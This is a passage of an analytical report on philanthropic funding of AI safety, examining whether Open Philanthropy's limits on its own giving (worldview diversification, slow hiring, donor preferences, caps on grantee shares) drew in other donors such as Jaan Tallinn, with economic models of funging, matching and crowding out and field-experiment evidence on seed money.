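# Did Open Philanthropy's restraint draw new philanthropists into AI safety?

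## How much did Open Philanthropy give to AI safety, and in what ways did it hold back?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long outspent the rest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders that the charity platform Manifund keeps up to date, lists a 2025 total of $409m for Coefficient Giving and $60m for the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy.

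For most of its history, Open Philanthropy gave only a small part of its money to AI safety. Other philanthropists have since arrived, and they may have done so because Open Philanthropy left work unfunded. Testing that idea requires knowing what it didn't fund and why. A funder that can't hire enough staff will leave different work unfunded from one whose donors dislike certain grantees.

### Good Ventures and its grantmaker

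Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started in 2011. The foundation never hired its own grantmaking staff. Tuna explained in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that the couple instead set up a separate project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and meant its research to be useful to any donor with similar principles. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent of GiveWell since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it reported that the couple had given over $4bn through the partnership and repeated their plan to spend down the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

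Open Philanthropy does not own this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that "Open Philanthropy recommends grants; we're not a foundation," in a passage that a reader quoted beneath the organization's summary of its 2023 review. The founders, Moskovitz and Tuna, make the final decision. So a group might have failed to get a grant because of Open Philanthropy's judgement, its workload, or what the founders were willing to pay for.

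Other donors mattered little until recently. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reports that they supplied about 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. They supplied over $200m in 2025.

### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of Open Philanthropy, set out the policy that governs how it splits its budget. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. If chickens matter morally even a little, campaigns against cages may do far more good per dollar than malaria nets. If the long-term future matters most, preventing global catastrophes may do more good than either. Karnofsky saw no reliable way to settle such disputes, and proposed putting significant money behind each worldview he found highly plausible.

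Part of his case is arithmetic. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten such sums and ten worldviews to choose from, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one sum does X good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5X in the best one. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview does 2 × 5X = 10X good, while putting one into each does 5X + 9X = 14X. Spreading the money therefore does more good even when the funder knows which worldview is best.

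The result depends heavily on how much better the best worldview is. If it is k times as good as the others, the comparison is between 2k and k + 9, so concentration wins once k exceeds nine. Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, which is roughly what someone convinced that AI threatens human extinction would say about AI safety. His other arguments do not depend on these numbers. In one, people with different values agree, before they know who will become rich, that whoever does will put some money into everyone's causes. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* gives a more everyday version, in which friends buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings. The foundation planned to divide its money into "buckets" and to treat each as if it belonged to a person with different values.

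Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the current policy, which divides funding among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" view. The organisation allocates money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". AI safety shares the catastrophic-risk portion with biosecurity.

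### AI safety spending by year

Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, but good yearly figures start only in 2024. For earlier years, an outside estimate from the forum LessWrong, repeated by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, puts AI safety giving at about $336m from 2017 to 2024, or 12 per cent of some $2.8bn. That averages $42m a year, close to the level Karnofsky had in mind in 2016, though the estimate is good only for the order of magnitude. Total giving grew greatly over the same period. A summary by Milan_Griffes (2019) of the organisation's own review put 2018 giving at well over $100m, plus about $70m for charities that GiveWell recommends. By 2023 the yearly total had passed $750m.

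Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and a likely total of more than $1bn for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Expressing these amounts as shares of the organisation's giving requires estimating its total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that it directed over $1bn in 2025, up by more than half from 2024, which implies something like $670m for 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100m in 2024, about 15 per cent of the total, which implies a similar figure. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that $2bn was expected for 2026.

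| Period | AI safety | All giving | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 (outside estimate) | about $336m | about $2.8bn | about 12% |
| 2024 | $168m | roughly $670m | about 25% |
| 2025 | $351m | over $1bn | about a third |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1bn | about $2bn | about half |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others. The official figures include fieldbuilding (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field), and the outside estimate may well leave much of that out. Part of the apparent jump from 12 to 25 per cent could therefore come from the difference in definitions. The 2026 share is also uncertain. Berger told Smith in late August that spending so far was more than twice the previous year's, which, read literally, puts the final total above $2bn and the AI share below half.

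The official totals are hard to check against the public grants database. For 2025, Manifund counted 189 grants worth $324.3m in Coefficient Giving's AI fund and 43 worth $85.0m in its fund for global catastrophic risks generally. Together these make the $409m in the bulletin, but the second fund is not purely for AI, and the AI fund's list is incomplete. Its total is less than the $351m that Coefficient Giving says it committed, and its 189 grants are fewer than the 200-odd that Berger credited to technical safety alone. The gap is much wider for 2026. By 1 November the AI fund's list had reached only $240.6m, and it lacked the organisation's largest ever AI safety grant, $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Entries also change after publication. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97.0m to $85.0m in two weeks.

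The database also generally leaves out money that donors other than Good Ventures give on Open Philanthropy's advice. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy does not want undue credit for those donors' work. It is also unclear whether any of these totals include what Moskovitz gives through other channels. In 2026 he supplied $29.03m of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking process that the investor Jaan Tallinn had previously paid for. The official figures are for commitments, so a three-year grant presumably counts in full in the year it is approved.

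None of this changes the main trend, a sixfold rise in two years. The rise seems to have exceeded the organisation's own plans. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. In a spring recruitment notice, Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1bn to AI safety and biological risks combined, but by September its giving to AI safety alone was due to exceed that sum. Coefficient Giving did not fund the rise by cutting other causes. In the same year it committed $1bn to global health, which GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) discusses.

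### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint here means any way in which the largest funder gives AI safety less than it could. The clearest example is worldview diversification, which deliberately limits the cause's share of the budget. That limit still applies, and Berger wrote in his 2026 letter of "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". It is harder to say how often the limit actually held back an AI grant. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was enough money for every grant that met his standards. Few people worked on AI safety then, so there was little to fund. The first grant to the training programme now called MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for what was then a side project of some students. A small grants budget is weak evidence of restraint where there was little "room for more funding", which is funders' term for how much more money an organisation or field could use well,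 on top of what it already expects to receive.

Slow spending was partly a choice. A foundation that plans to give away a fortune over decades has to set a funding bar, which is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant now. A higher bar keeps more money back for later. Karnofsky (2016) discussed where to set the bar in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, when the rough benchmark was the good that the same money would do as cash given to poor people. Two years later, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the organisation was weighing bigger budgets for its near-term causes against "holding resources in reserve for later investment in long-termist work", the category that includes AI safety.

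Open Philanthropy's slow spending in 2024 looks much less like a deliberate attempt to leave room for other funders. It committed roughly $50m to technical AI safety research that year, and Berger wrote afterwards that the "rate of spending was too slow" and that the organisation was now "playing catchup". He blamed trouble hiring senior staff, including a failed search for someone to run the programme, and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. No one on the staff was clearly responsible for AI information security, which includes protecting models from theft. Spending on technical work more than tripled in 2025, once the grants team had grown, but the organisation still wrote in its 2026 recruitment notice that its "biggest bottleneck is people,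 not funding".

Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy, made the deliberate decision not to fund certain kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before Open Philanthropy took that name, gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". Good Ventures had also withdrawn from several areas of work in 2024. That year Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, mentioned on a forum (as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's Quick takes*) that other funders had supported some of the organisations it had left. A larger Good Ventures budget would not close these gaps, because they were not caused by a lack of money. This is one reason Open Philanthropy could tell new donors that it typically had opportunities for them two to five times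 as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That figure is Open Philanthropy's own estimate, made in an appeal for donors.

US tax law also constrains policy work, regardless of what funders choose. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can take tax-deductible gifts but may do only a little lobbying. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Research charities can therefore have plenty of money while groups that lobby for AI legislation lack funding.

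Finally, a funder can limit its share of a grantee's budget. Outside AI, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures formally cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20 per cent of its expenses. Within AI safety, the pressure for such limits has come at least as much from grantees, many of which want no more than a minority of their money from any one source. These limits work somewhat like matching. If a group will take at most a fraction s of its budget from Good Ventures, each outside dollar makes room for s/(1 − s) dollars more from the foundation. That is one dollar if the limit is one half, but only 25 cents if it is one fifth. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered explicit one-to-one matches.

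However, a smaller grant did not always leave room for other donors. In the comments on the 2023 review, an anonymous member of an AI safety project said the project had received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund during funding talks with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and early 2023. Open Philanthropy then offered enough for the lower of the project's budget scenarios, minus that $200,000. The other funder's gift had in effect saved Open Philanthropy money and given the project nothing extra. An Open Philanthropy employee, who could not identify the case, agreed that after agreeing to a grant it was "not good to fully funge against incoming funds", meaning to cut one's own grant because another donor gave. In this case, it turned out, Open Philanthropy had promised nothing before the other money arrived.

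### Was leaving room for others a stated reason?

Open Philanthropy limited its share of grantees' budgets to bring in other donors. It offered formal matches "to encourage grantees to diversify their donors", and it argued that policy groups especially gain influence from having funders who suit their politics or their country. It gave different reasons for its other kinds of restraint. It attributed the limit on AI safety's share of its giving to moral uncertainty and diminishing returns, its slow spending in 2024 to hiring and past results, and its exclusion of some work to its donors' preferences.

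In 2016, Karnofsky expected that giving tens of millions a year would "greatly improve the chances that the cause pulls in other sources of funding", and Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* repeats the point. On this view, giving attracts later donors by building a field they can recognise and trust, and the reason to stop at some level is that further dollars do less good. Nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have argued that AI safety should get less so that others would have to step in.

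Open Philanthropy did recruit other donors. It invited applicants for AI grants to let it pass their proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists, each of whom, it said, gave far less to the cause than it did. It began working seriously with outside donors in 2024, when Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders wanted and Open Philanthropy's staff had attention to spare. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was listing a possible "wave of new philanthropic funding" among its reasons to spend more, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. Any comparison of its giving with that of new donors therefore also has to allow for the effect of expected donations on its own spending.

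### The two questions

Whether Open Philanthropy's restraint caused other funders to enter AI safety depends on what those funders would have done had it given more. A donor is evidence for the idea if they stepped in because they saw a group go unfunded, but not if they were coming anyway or came because ten years of Open Philanthropy's grants had produced organisations worth supporting.

The other question is whether AI safety still counts as underfunded, given how much money people who hold shares in AI companies such as Anthropic are expected to give. Open Philanthropy called efforts to reduce the risks of AI "profoundly underfunded" in October 2025, partly based on a comparison with climate philanthropy. Its own AI safety giving has since nearly tripled. The money expected from the shareholders has mostly not arrived yet, but they have the means to give far more than Good Ventures ever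 has.

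## How could one funder's restraint bring other donors in, or keep them out?

A donor who knows that a much richer foundation will pay for a charity anyway has little reason to pay for it as well. If the foundation visibly declines to cover the full cost, the donor's money makes a difference again. This is the simplest way Open Philanthropy's restraint could have drawn others into AI safety. But restraint could also put newcomers off, because donors learn from a big foundation's grants which groups are worth backing, and some of those groups would not exist without the grants.

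The people who advised Good Ventures argued about this in public a decade ago, though mostly over malaria nets and deworming pills.

### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from December 2014, starts with two donors, Alice and Bob. A charity can use $X more, and each would give all of it if nobody else did. If Alice learns of Bob's plan, her best move is to give nothing and spend her money on something else she likes. The same is true for Bob, so each gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other, while the charity goes without the money. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest and each give half.

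GiveWell faced a real case of this problem that year. A donor privately told its staff about a plan to give $1m to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity should get at most $6.3m, and the donor thought $8.3m. If GiveWell had counted the $1m towards its own target, it would have steered other donors elsewhere, and the charity would have ended up with $6.3m, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the total would have been $7.3m. GiveWell set the target at $6.8m, midway between those two totals. Later that month, in part II of the same discussion, it offered the same terms to anyone who disagreed with its targets.

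Good Ventures expected to give more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. It could have waited for them to give and then topped up each charity to its target. GiveWell advised against this because a donor's gift to one charity would then only have moved Good Ventures' money to another. Good Ventures instead announced its grants before the December giving season.

### Funging, matching and splitting

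GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) sorts a funder's possible responses to other donors into three kinds. Suppose a group can use $10m, a large funder would fund all of it, and a newcomer has $4m to give.

Under funging, the large funder waits to see what the newcomer gives and then covers the rest, so it pays $6m and the group gets its full $10m. Under splitting, the large funder commits in advance to a fixed share, here half, so it pays $5m whatever anyone else gives, and the group gets $9m. Under one-to-one matching, the large funder matches the newcomer's $4m, and the group gets $8m.

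| Approach | Large funder gives | Group receives | Group would receive without the newcomer | Each newcomer dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $6m | $10m | $10m | nothing |
| Splitting, half and half | $5m | $9m | $5m | $1 |
| Matching, one to one | $4m | $8m | nothing | $2 |
| Splitting, then filling half of the rest | $5.5m | $9.5m | $7.5m | 50 cents |

The better an approach is at filling the funding gap, the less reason it gives a newcomer to donate. Under funging, the large funder keeps $4m it would otherwise have spent on the group, so the newcomer has in effect paid for whatever the large funder supports next. A newcomer who shares the large funder's priorities may not mind this, but one who came because their priorities differ will.

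The approach in the last row comes from GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), notes from a call with an economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali had not come across splitting before but thought it defensible. He said economists had studied matching far more because fundraisers use it far more. He also expected donors to react slowly to funging. They might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts made no difference, but in experiments people do eventually work out their incentives.

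In 2015, GiveWell chose splitting for its top charities. It advised Good Ventures to give either the full cost of the most valuable needs, which was $24.9m, or half the cost of a wider set, which was about $44.4m, whichever was more. GiveWell worried that if Good Ventures filled every good gap it found, other donors would learn to avoid the causes it was interested in. But it added that other donors' incentives matter less when a grant has no other natural supporters, and AI safety in 2015 was close to that situation, with few people working on it and fewer funding it. The rule lasted only until 2016, when Good Ventures began giving to GiveWell's charities from a budget it set with Open Philanthropy, regardless of the size of the charities' gaps.

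### When holding back pays

Restraint has a cost, because good work goes without money that the large funder could have supplied. Suppose the funder withholds R dollars from work that does v units of good per dollar, and spends them on something that does w units. It loses R(v − w). Suppose also that the room this leaves induces newcomers to put N dollars into the work, and that this money would otherwise have gone to uses worth u units per dollar. The gain is N(v − u). So restraint does more good than full funding if

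N(v − u) > R(v − w).

In the splitting example, the funder withholds R = $5m. With v = 1 and u = 0.1, the newcomer would otherwise have spent the money on something of little value. If the funder's alternative is nearly as good as the work it held back from (w = 0.8), restraint loses the equivalent of $1m of that work, and newcomers must bring about $1.1m to make up for it. If w = 0.2, the loss is $4m and newcomers must bring about $4.4m. The newcomer's $4m is enough in the first case but not in the second.

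How someone judges Open Philanthropy's restraint therefore depends heavily on what they think of its other causes. Someone convinced that AI is the main threat to humanity will put w close to zero for money that went to global health instead, and will want to see nearly as much new money as Open Philanthropy withheld. Under worldview diversification, w may be close to v, or at least the funder declines to say that w is lower. Little is then lost through restraint, and it could be the right policy even if no new donor ever came. For money that the funder saved, w is the value of the grant it makes later, which is low if the important work has to happen soon.

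N includes only money that came because Open Philanthropy left room for it. If the newcomer would have given $4m to the group anyway, N is zero. If they would have given it to another AI safety group of similar quality, u is nearly as high as v and the gain is close to zero. The total that other funders gave while Open Philanthropy held back will therefore usually overstate N.

### The dispute over splitting

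Ben Hoffman, who had worked with both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, thought the 2015 policy was a mistake. His main objection amounts to a claim that u is high. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism* (2016), he argued that donors whom a large funder crowds out "don't just go home and sulk" but move to their next-best option. Since they liked the same charity as the large funder, it would probably like their second choice too. If u is 0.8 instead of 0.1 in the cheaper of the two examples, the newcomers must bring $5m, the full amount the funder withheld, instead of $1.1m. Restraint also had a concrete downside, since GiveWell estimated at the time that $3,500 for malaria nets saved a child's life.

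*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* (2017), a shorter version by Hoffman, further objects that GiveWell was guarding against freeloading by small donors who had shown no sign of it. It adds that Good Ventures was so much richer than those donors that its fair share looked closer to 80 per cent or above than to 50. Hoffman also thought that paying half was misleading, because onlookers would conclude that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money but couldn't afford to pay for the rest. He called the result "funding gap theater" and suggested refunds for donors who felt misled.

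Karnofsky replied under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He wrote that in 2015 he had expected Good Ventures' last dollar to do less good than a dollar to the top charities, but not much less. He thought the other donors' dollars would have gone to less useful things, and that he had a good idea what most of them were. In the terms used above, v − w was small and v − u was larger. He guessed that this was enough to justify splitting. He also feared a pattern in which Good Ventures entered a cause and everyone else left, which would have been hard to reverse.

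A fair share based on what individuals currently gave would have rewarded them for giving little, and Karnofsky expected their giving to grow. Fifty per cent was plausible as a long-run share, and so plainly arbitrary that nobody could suspect GiveWell of adjusting it to donors' behaviour. By the time he wrote this, he had changed his mind about the last dollar and thought it would probably do more good than a dollar given to the top charities. With w above v, Good Ventures no longer needed other donors to justify holding back.

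Neither of them measured how many donors would have left or what those donors would have done instead. A reader of Hoffman's first essay disputed the line about sulking.

The objection is partly right. Some donors give only because someone has found them an unusually good opportunity, and they would not spend the hours needed to find another. Others would try but choose worse, because judging charities is hard. In AI safety, u probably varies between donors. It is high for someone who already follows the field and would otherwise back a different safety group, so restraint gains little by attracting them. A technology founder who would otherwise have paid for a university building has a low u.

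The incentive also works only on people who watch what the large funder does. Karnofsky doubted that most of GiveWell's donors, even the very large ones, based their giving on Open Philanthropy's opinions, and many had never heard of it. Donors to AI safety are more likely to have heard of it, but that can cause a different problem. Hoffman thought the worst crowding out was of attention rather than money. He knew of several people who had been reluctant to look into a possible grant for fear of interfering with Open Philanthropy's work. Funding half of each gap does not remove that reluctance. He proposed that Open Philanthropy publish what it was investigating, what it had dropped and why.

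### Gaps that carry over

Splitting also protects newcomers less than the example suggests. In 2014, a long-standing donor told GiveWell that all donations are eventually fungible, because a charity that gets too much one year will get a smaller recommendation the next. Carl Shulman, whose argument Hoffman took up, applied this reasoning to splitting.

Suppose any unmet part of the $10m need carries over to the next year, and the large funder pays half of what remains each year. After the first year, $5m remains without the newcomer, and $1m remains with the newcomer's $4m. In the second year the large funder therefore pays $0.5m instead of $2.5m, which leaves the group only $2m better off for the newcomer's gift. That falls to $1m after the third year and $0.5m after the fourth, an eighth of what the newcomer gave, because the large funder keeps giving less than it would have without the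 gift.

This assumes that unmet needs last for ever. If a fraction x of them lapses each year before the large funder returns, then a fraction 2x/(1 + x) of the newcomer's gift has a lasting effect, because it pays for things that would otherwise never have happened. That is 18 per cent, or about $0.7m of the $4m, if a tenth of needs lapse each year, and 67 per cent if half do. Needs in AI safety probably lapse fast, since a researcher who can't get a grant takes another job and a bill passes or fails without the group that wanted to work on it. The newcomer's gift may even lead the large funder to give more, if it lets a young organisation hire this year and so need more money next year.

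### Crowding out in theory

Economists have a standard account of why one person's gift reduces another's. In 1986 Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian analysed donors who care about their own spending and the total a public good receives, but not about who pays for it. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists the model's implications, including that if a government taxes such donors a fixed sum and spends it on the public good, they cut their own gifts by the same amount. A donor who would have given $100 but now pays a $30 tax gives $70, which restores the outcome they had originally chosen.

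A foundation's grant takes no money from other donors, so it displaces slightly less of their giving than a tax-funded grant would. For example, a newcomer with $40m for all good causes might want AI safety to receive a tenth of the sum of that budget and whatever others give to AI safety. If nobody else gives, the newcomer gives $4m. If a large funder gives $1m, the newcomer wants a total of $4.1m and gives $3.1m, so each dollar from the large funder displaces 90 cents of the newcomer's giving. Once the large funder gives about $4.4m, the newcomer gives nothing.

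Real donors cannot be much like this. Coefficient Giving's $351m in 2025 would have deterred anyone with those tastes and a budget below about $3.2bn, yet Longview Philanthropy alone accounted for $60m that year. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, gives two standard reasons why the result can fail. Donors may get satisfaction from the act of giving, which economists call a "warm glow", or they may value what their own money funds more than what other people's money funds. For example, a conservative who funds a conservative AI policy group gets something that no grant from Good Ventures could have supplied.

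### Large gifts that attract others

In 1998, James Andreoni showed how a large gift could lead other people to give more. Some projects are useless until they raise a minimum sum. If no single donor would pay that much, each may give nothing because they expect the others to give nothing. An early gift that brings the remainder within reach gives them a reason to contribute.

List and Lucking-Reiley tested this with a real appeal in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 Florida households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to fund a $3,000 computer for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They told each group that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price, and promised half the groups refunds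 if the appeal fell short.

| Seed money | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

The households gave most when the centre had the least left to raise. Between the lowest and highest levels of seed money, each extra dollar brought in about 79 cents more from them. Promising a refund raised giving by only about a fifth. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent of the computer is a new organisation that needs a year's salaries before it can do anything. A large funder that paid only half of those salaries and waited for others to cover the rest might attract no other donors.

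Conditional gifts seem to draw less money from other donors than unconditional ones. In 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to over 25,000 people to raise money for a project for disadvantaged children. *Testing consumer theory* describes how some letters simply announced a €60,000 gift from an anonymous donor, while others offered to match what the recipient gave. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found that recipients gave more of their own money after the plain announcement. Under matching, people treated the match as a substitute for part of their own giving. So in the earlier example, newcomers may not give more even though matching means each dollar they give adds $2.

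A large gift may also persuade others that a charity is good, especially if they believe the giver has vetted it. Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, tested this with TechnoServe, an anti-poverty charity. They sent letters to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter offered to match each dollar given with two more, but only half named the Gates Foundation as the source. Naming it raised the response rate from 0.84 to 1.06 per cent and the money raised per letter from 31 to 44 cents. The effect was about five times as large among people who had given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported, and who presumably knew the foundation's work.

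Karlan and List prefer the explanation that the foundation's name was a sign of quality, but they do not rule out fascination with a famous couple. In their survey, mentioning the foundation's support raised the share of people who rated TechnoServe highly from 27 to 35 per cent, though the effect was not significant on the full five-point scale.

Their review of the theory describes a model, published by Andreoni in 2006, in which only an extraordinarily large gift from a rich donor can show that a charity is of high quality, since a rich donor can afford to make modest gifts to mediocre ones. If a funder as rich as Good Ventures gives a group half of what it asks for, other donors may therefore think the funder has doubts about the group, unless the funder explains why it gave less.

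Large grants also create organisations that later donors can fund. In an October 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed among its grantees the research group Epoch AI, founded in 2022, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses had trained over 4,500 people. No experiment measures this effect, which takes years to appear, but it may be the largest of the effects described here. It also means that restraint can keep new donors out, because they can't fill a funding gap at an organisation that never started.

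### Very rich donors

The largest single gift in the Florida experiment was $250. The donors who matter for AI safety can give millions, and the evidence on such donors is limited.

The closest study is *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (Levin, Levitt and List, 2016). In 2009 the researchers sent letters to 5,675 people on the donor list of the University of Chicago's business school. The median recipient could afford to give more than $25,000 a year. Some recipients also got a signed book, an invitation to a talk, or an offer to match their gift. Over the next three and a half years, those who got one of these extras gave on average over $8,000 more than those who got only the letter. But the estimate was only borderline significant, and removing one donor who gave $10m cut it roughly in half. Little of the extra money arrived while the matching offers were open.

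The extra money came entirely from larger gifts by people who had given in the previous two years, and the number of people giving did not rise. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such methods to bring new donors into a field. Levin and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" in the version they published in 2023. In *High-Capacity Donors’ Preferences for Charitable Giving*, Alston and colleagues found that high-income donors to a Texas A&M University fundraising body did not respond to letters or e-mails, and concluded that such donors need more personal contact.

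The direction of these effects may still carry over to the very rich, but the sizes almost certainly don't. Someone about to give $10m can hire an adviser or call Open Philanthropy and ask why it gave only half, so the size of a grant matters less as a crude signal. The giver's dilemma is also easier to solve, because a few large donors can negotiate and thousands of small ones can't. Who talks to these donors may therefore matter more than how much the largest funder leaves for others to fund.

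### Two cases from AI safety

The project that received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and then got $200,000 less from Open Philanthropy, is the best-documented example of funging in the field. A commenter initially made a more serious accusation, reporting second-hand that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant and then cut it on learning of the other money. The commenter apologised after the project member corrected the order of events.

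The project member could see why Open Philanthropy had not wanted to pay the full amount on top of the other funder's money, but objected that it had made the deduction without talking to that funder, which gained nothing for its own priorities. The two sums were also not fully interchangeable, because part of the $200,000 could be used for anything, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant was for a particular programme. The member regretted not having made this clear, and did not know whether doing so would have changed the decision.

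Another researcher in the thread defended the practice from experience. Open Philanthropy had reduced its grant to him after he received a smaller one from elsewhere. He found this reasonable because the money was for a fixed period of work and he had no use for more. He added that some projects that do well on $100,000 would do badly on $200,000 because they would grow too fast. But he also saw that the practice gives grantees a reason to hide their other funding, and gives other funders a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support. These incentives are an example of the giver's dilemma, with Open Philanthropy in Bob's position.

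A grantmaker who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund described a compromise for when he and another funder of similar size disagree about how much an organisation should get. Each pays half the amount they favour. If one favours $1m and the other $1.4m, they pay $500,000 and $700,000, so the organisation gets the midpoint, $1.2m. The deworming charity's target in 2014 was a similar midpoint. The thread doesn't show how often Open Philanthropy deducted other funders' money, or whether any funder stayed away because of it.

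The limits that some grantees set on a single funder's share have the opposite effect, because they work like a donation match. If the group with the $10m gap sets its limit at half, the newcomer's $4m lets Good Ventures give $4m as well. Once the newcomer has given $5m, the gap is full, and any further gifts only replace Good Ventures' money.

Here the grantee creates the room for other donors by limiting Good Ventures' share of its funding, so Good Ventures could not have filled that room by giving more. The grantee may have good reasons for the limit, such as independence or political credibility. If these make an outside dollar worth twice as much to a policy group as one from Good Ventures, newcomers need to give only $2.1m, instead of $4.4m, to make up for $5m that Good Ventures did not give in the costlier of the earlier examples. But an outside dollar allows Good Ventures to add a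 matching one only if the grantee has reached its limit. If a group still gets well under half of its money from Good Ventures, Good Ventures could already have given more.

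## Did the room left by Open Philanthropy bring in Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian investor who pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, was supporting work on AI risk before Open Philanthropy existed, so Open Philanthropy's restraint can't explain why he entered the field. It may still explain how much he gave later and which groups he gave to. This has become harder to determine since 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, began giving through Tallinn's fund.

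### Tallinn's first gifts

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was one of the first groups to work on AI risk. He co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He also invested in the AI company DeepMind and served as one of its directors before Google bought it in early 2014.

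Berger dates Open Philanthropy's launch to 2014, and its first AI safety grants came a year later. One of them went to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to create. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, though he was far less well known than Elon Musk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019, when Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for four years, and its first round distributed only $2.01m. Tallinn had by then been giving to the cause for almost a decade, so even if Open Philanthropy's restraint prompted him to set up the fund, the main change was in how he chose grants.

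### Where his money comes from

Much of Tallinn's giving has depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge tied to that price. For 2024, the pledge's last year, he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price of $2,100, or $42m. He gave $51m in grants, plus $2m for overheads and software (Tallinn 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

The minimum therefore rose and fell with the cryptocurrency market, whatever Open Philanthropy did. Only the $9m above it could have been a response to gaps Tallinn saw in 2024. The pledge might have been smaller, or gone to other causes, if AI safety had looked well funded in 2020. But he had supported the field for so long that this seems unlikely to account for much of the money.

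Tallinn also owns part of Anthropic. Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* reports that he led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124m. He had mixed feelings, because a company focused on safety might still speed up the race to build AI. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were separate sources of money, but they trusted some of the same people, and Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

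### How the S-process divides money

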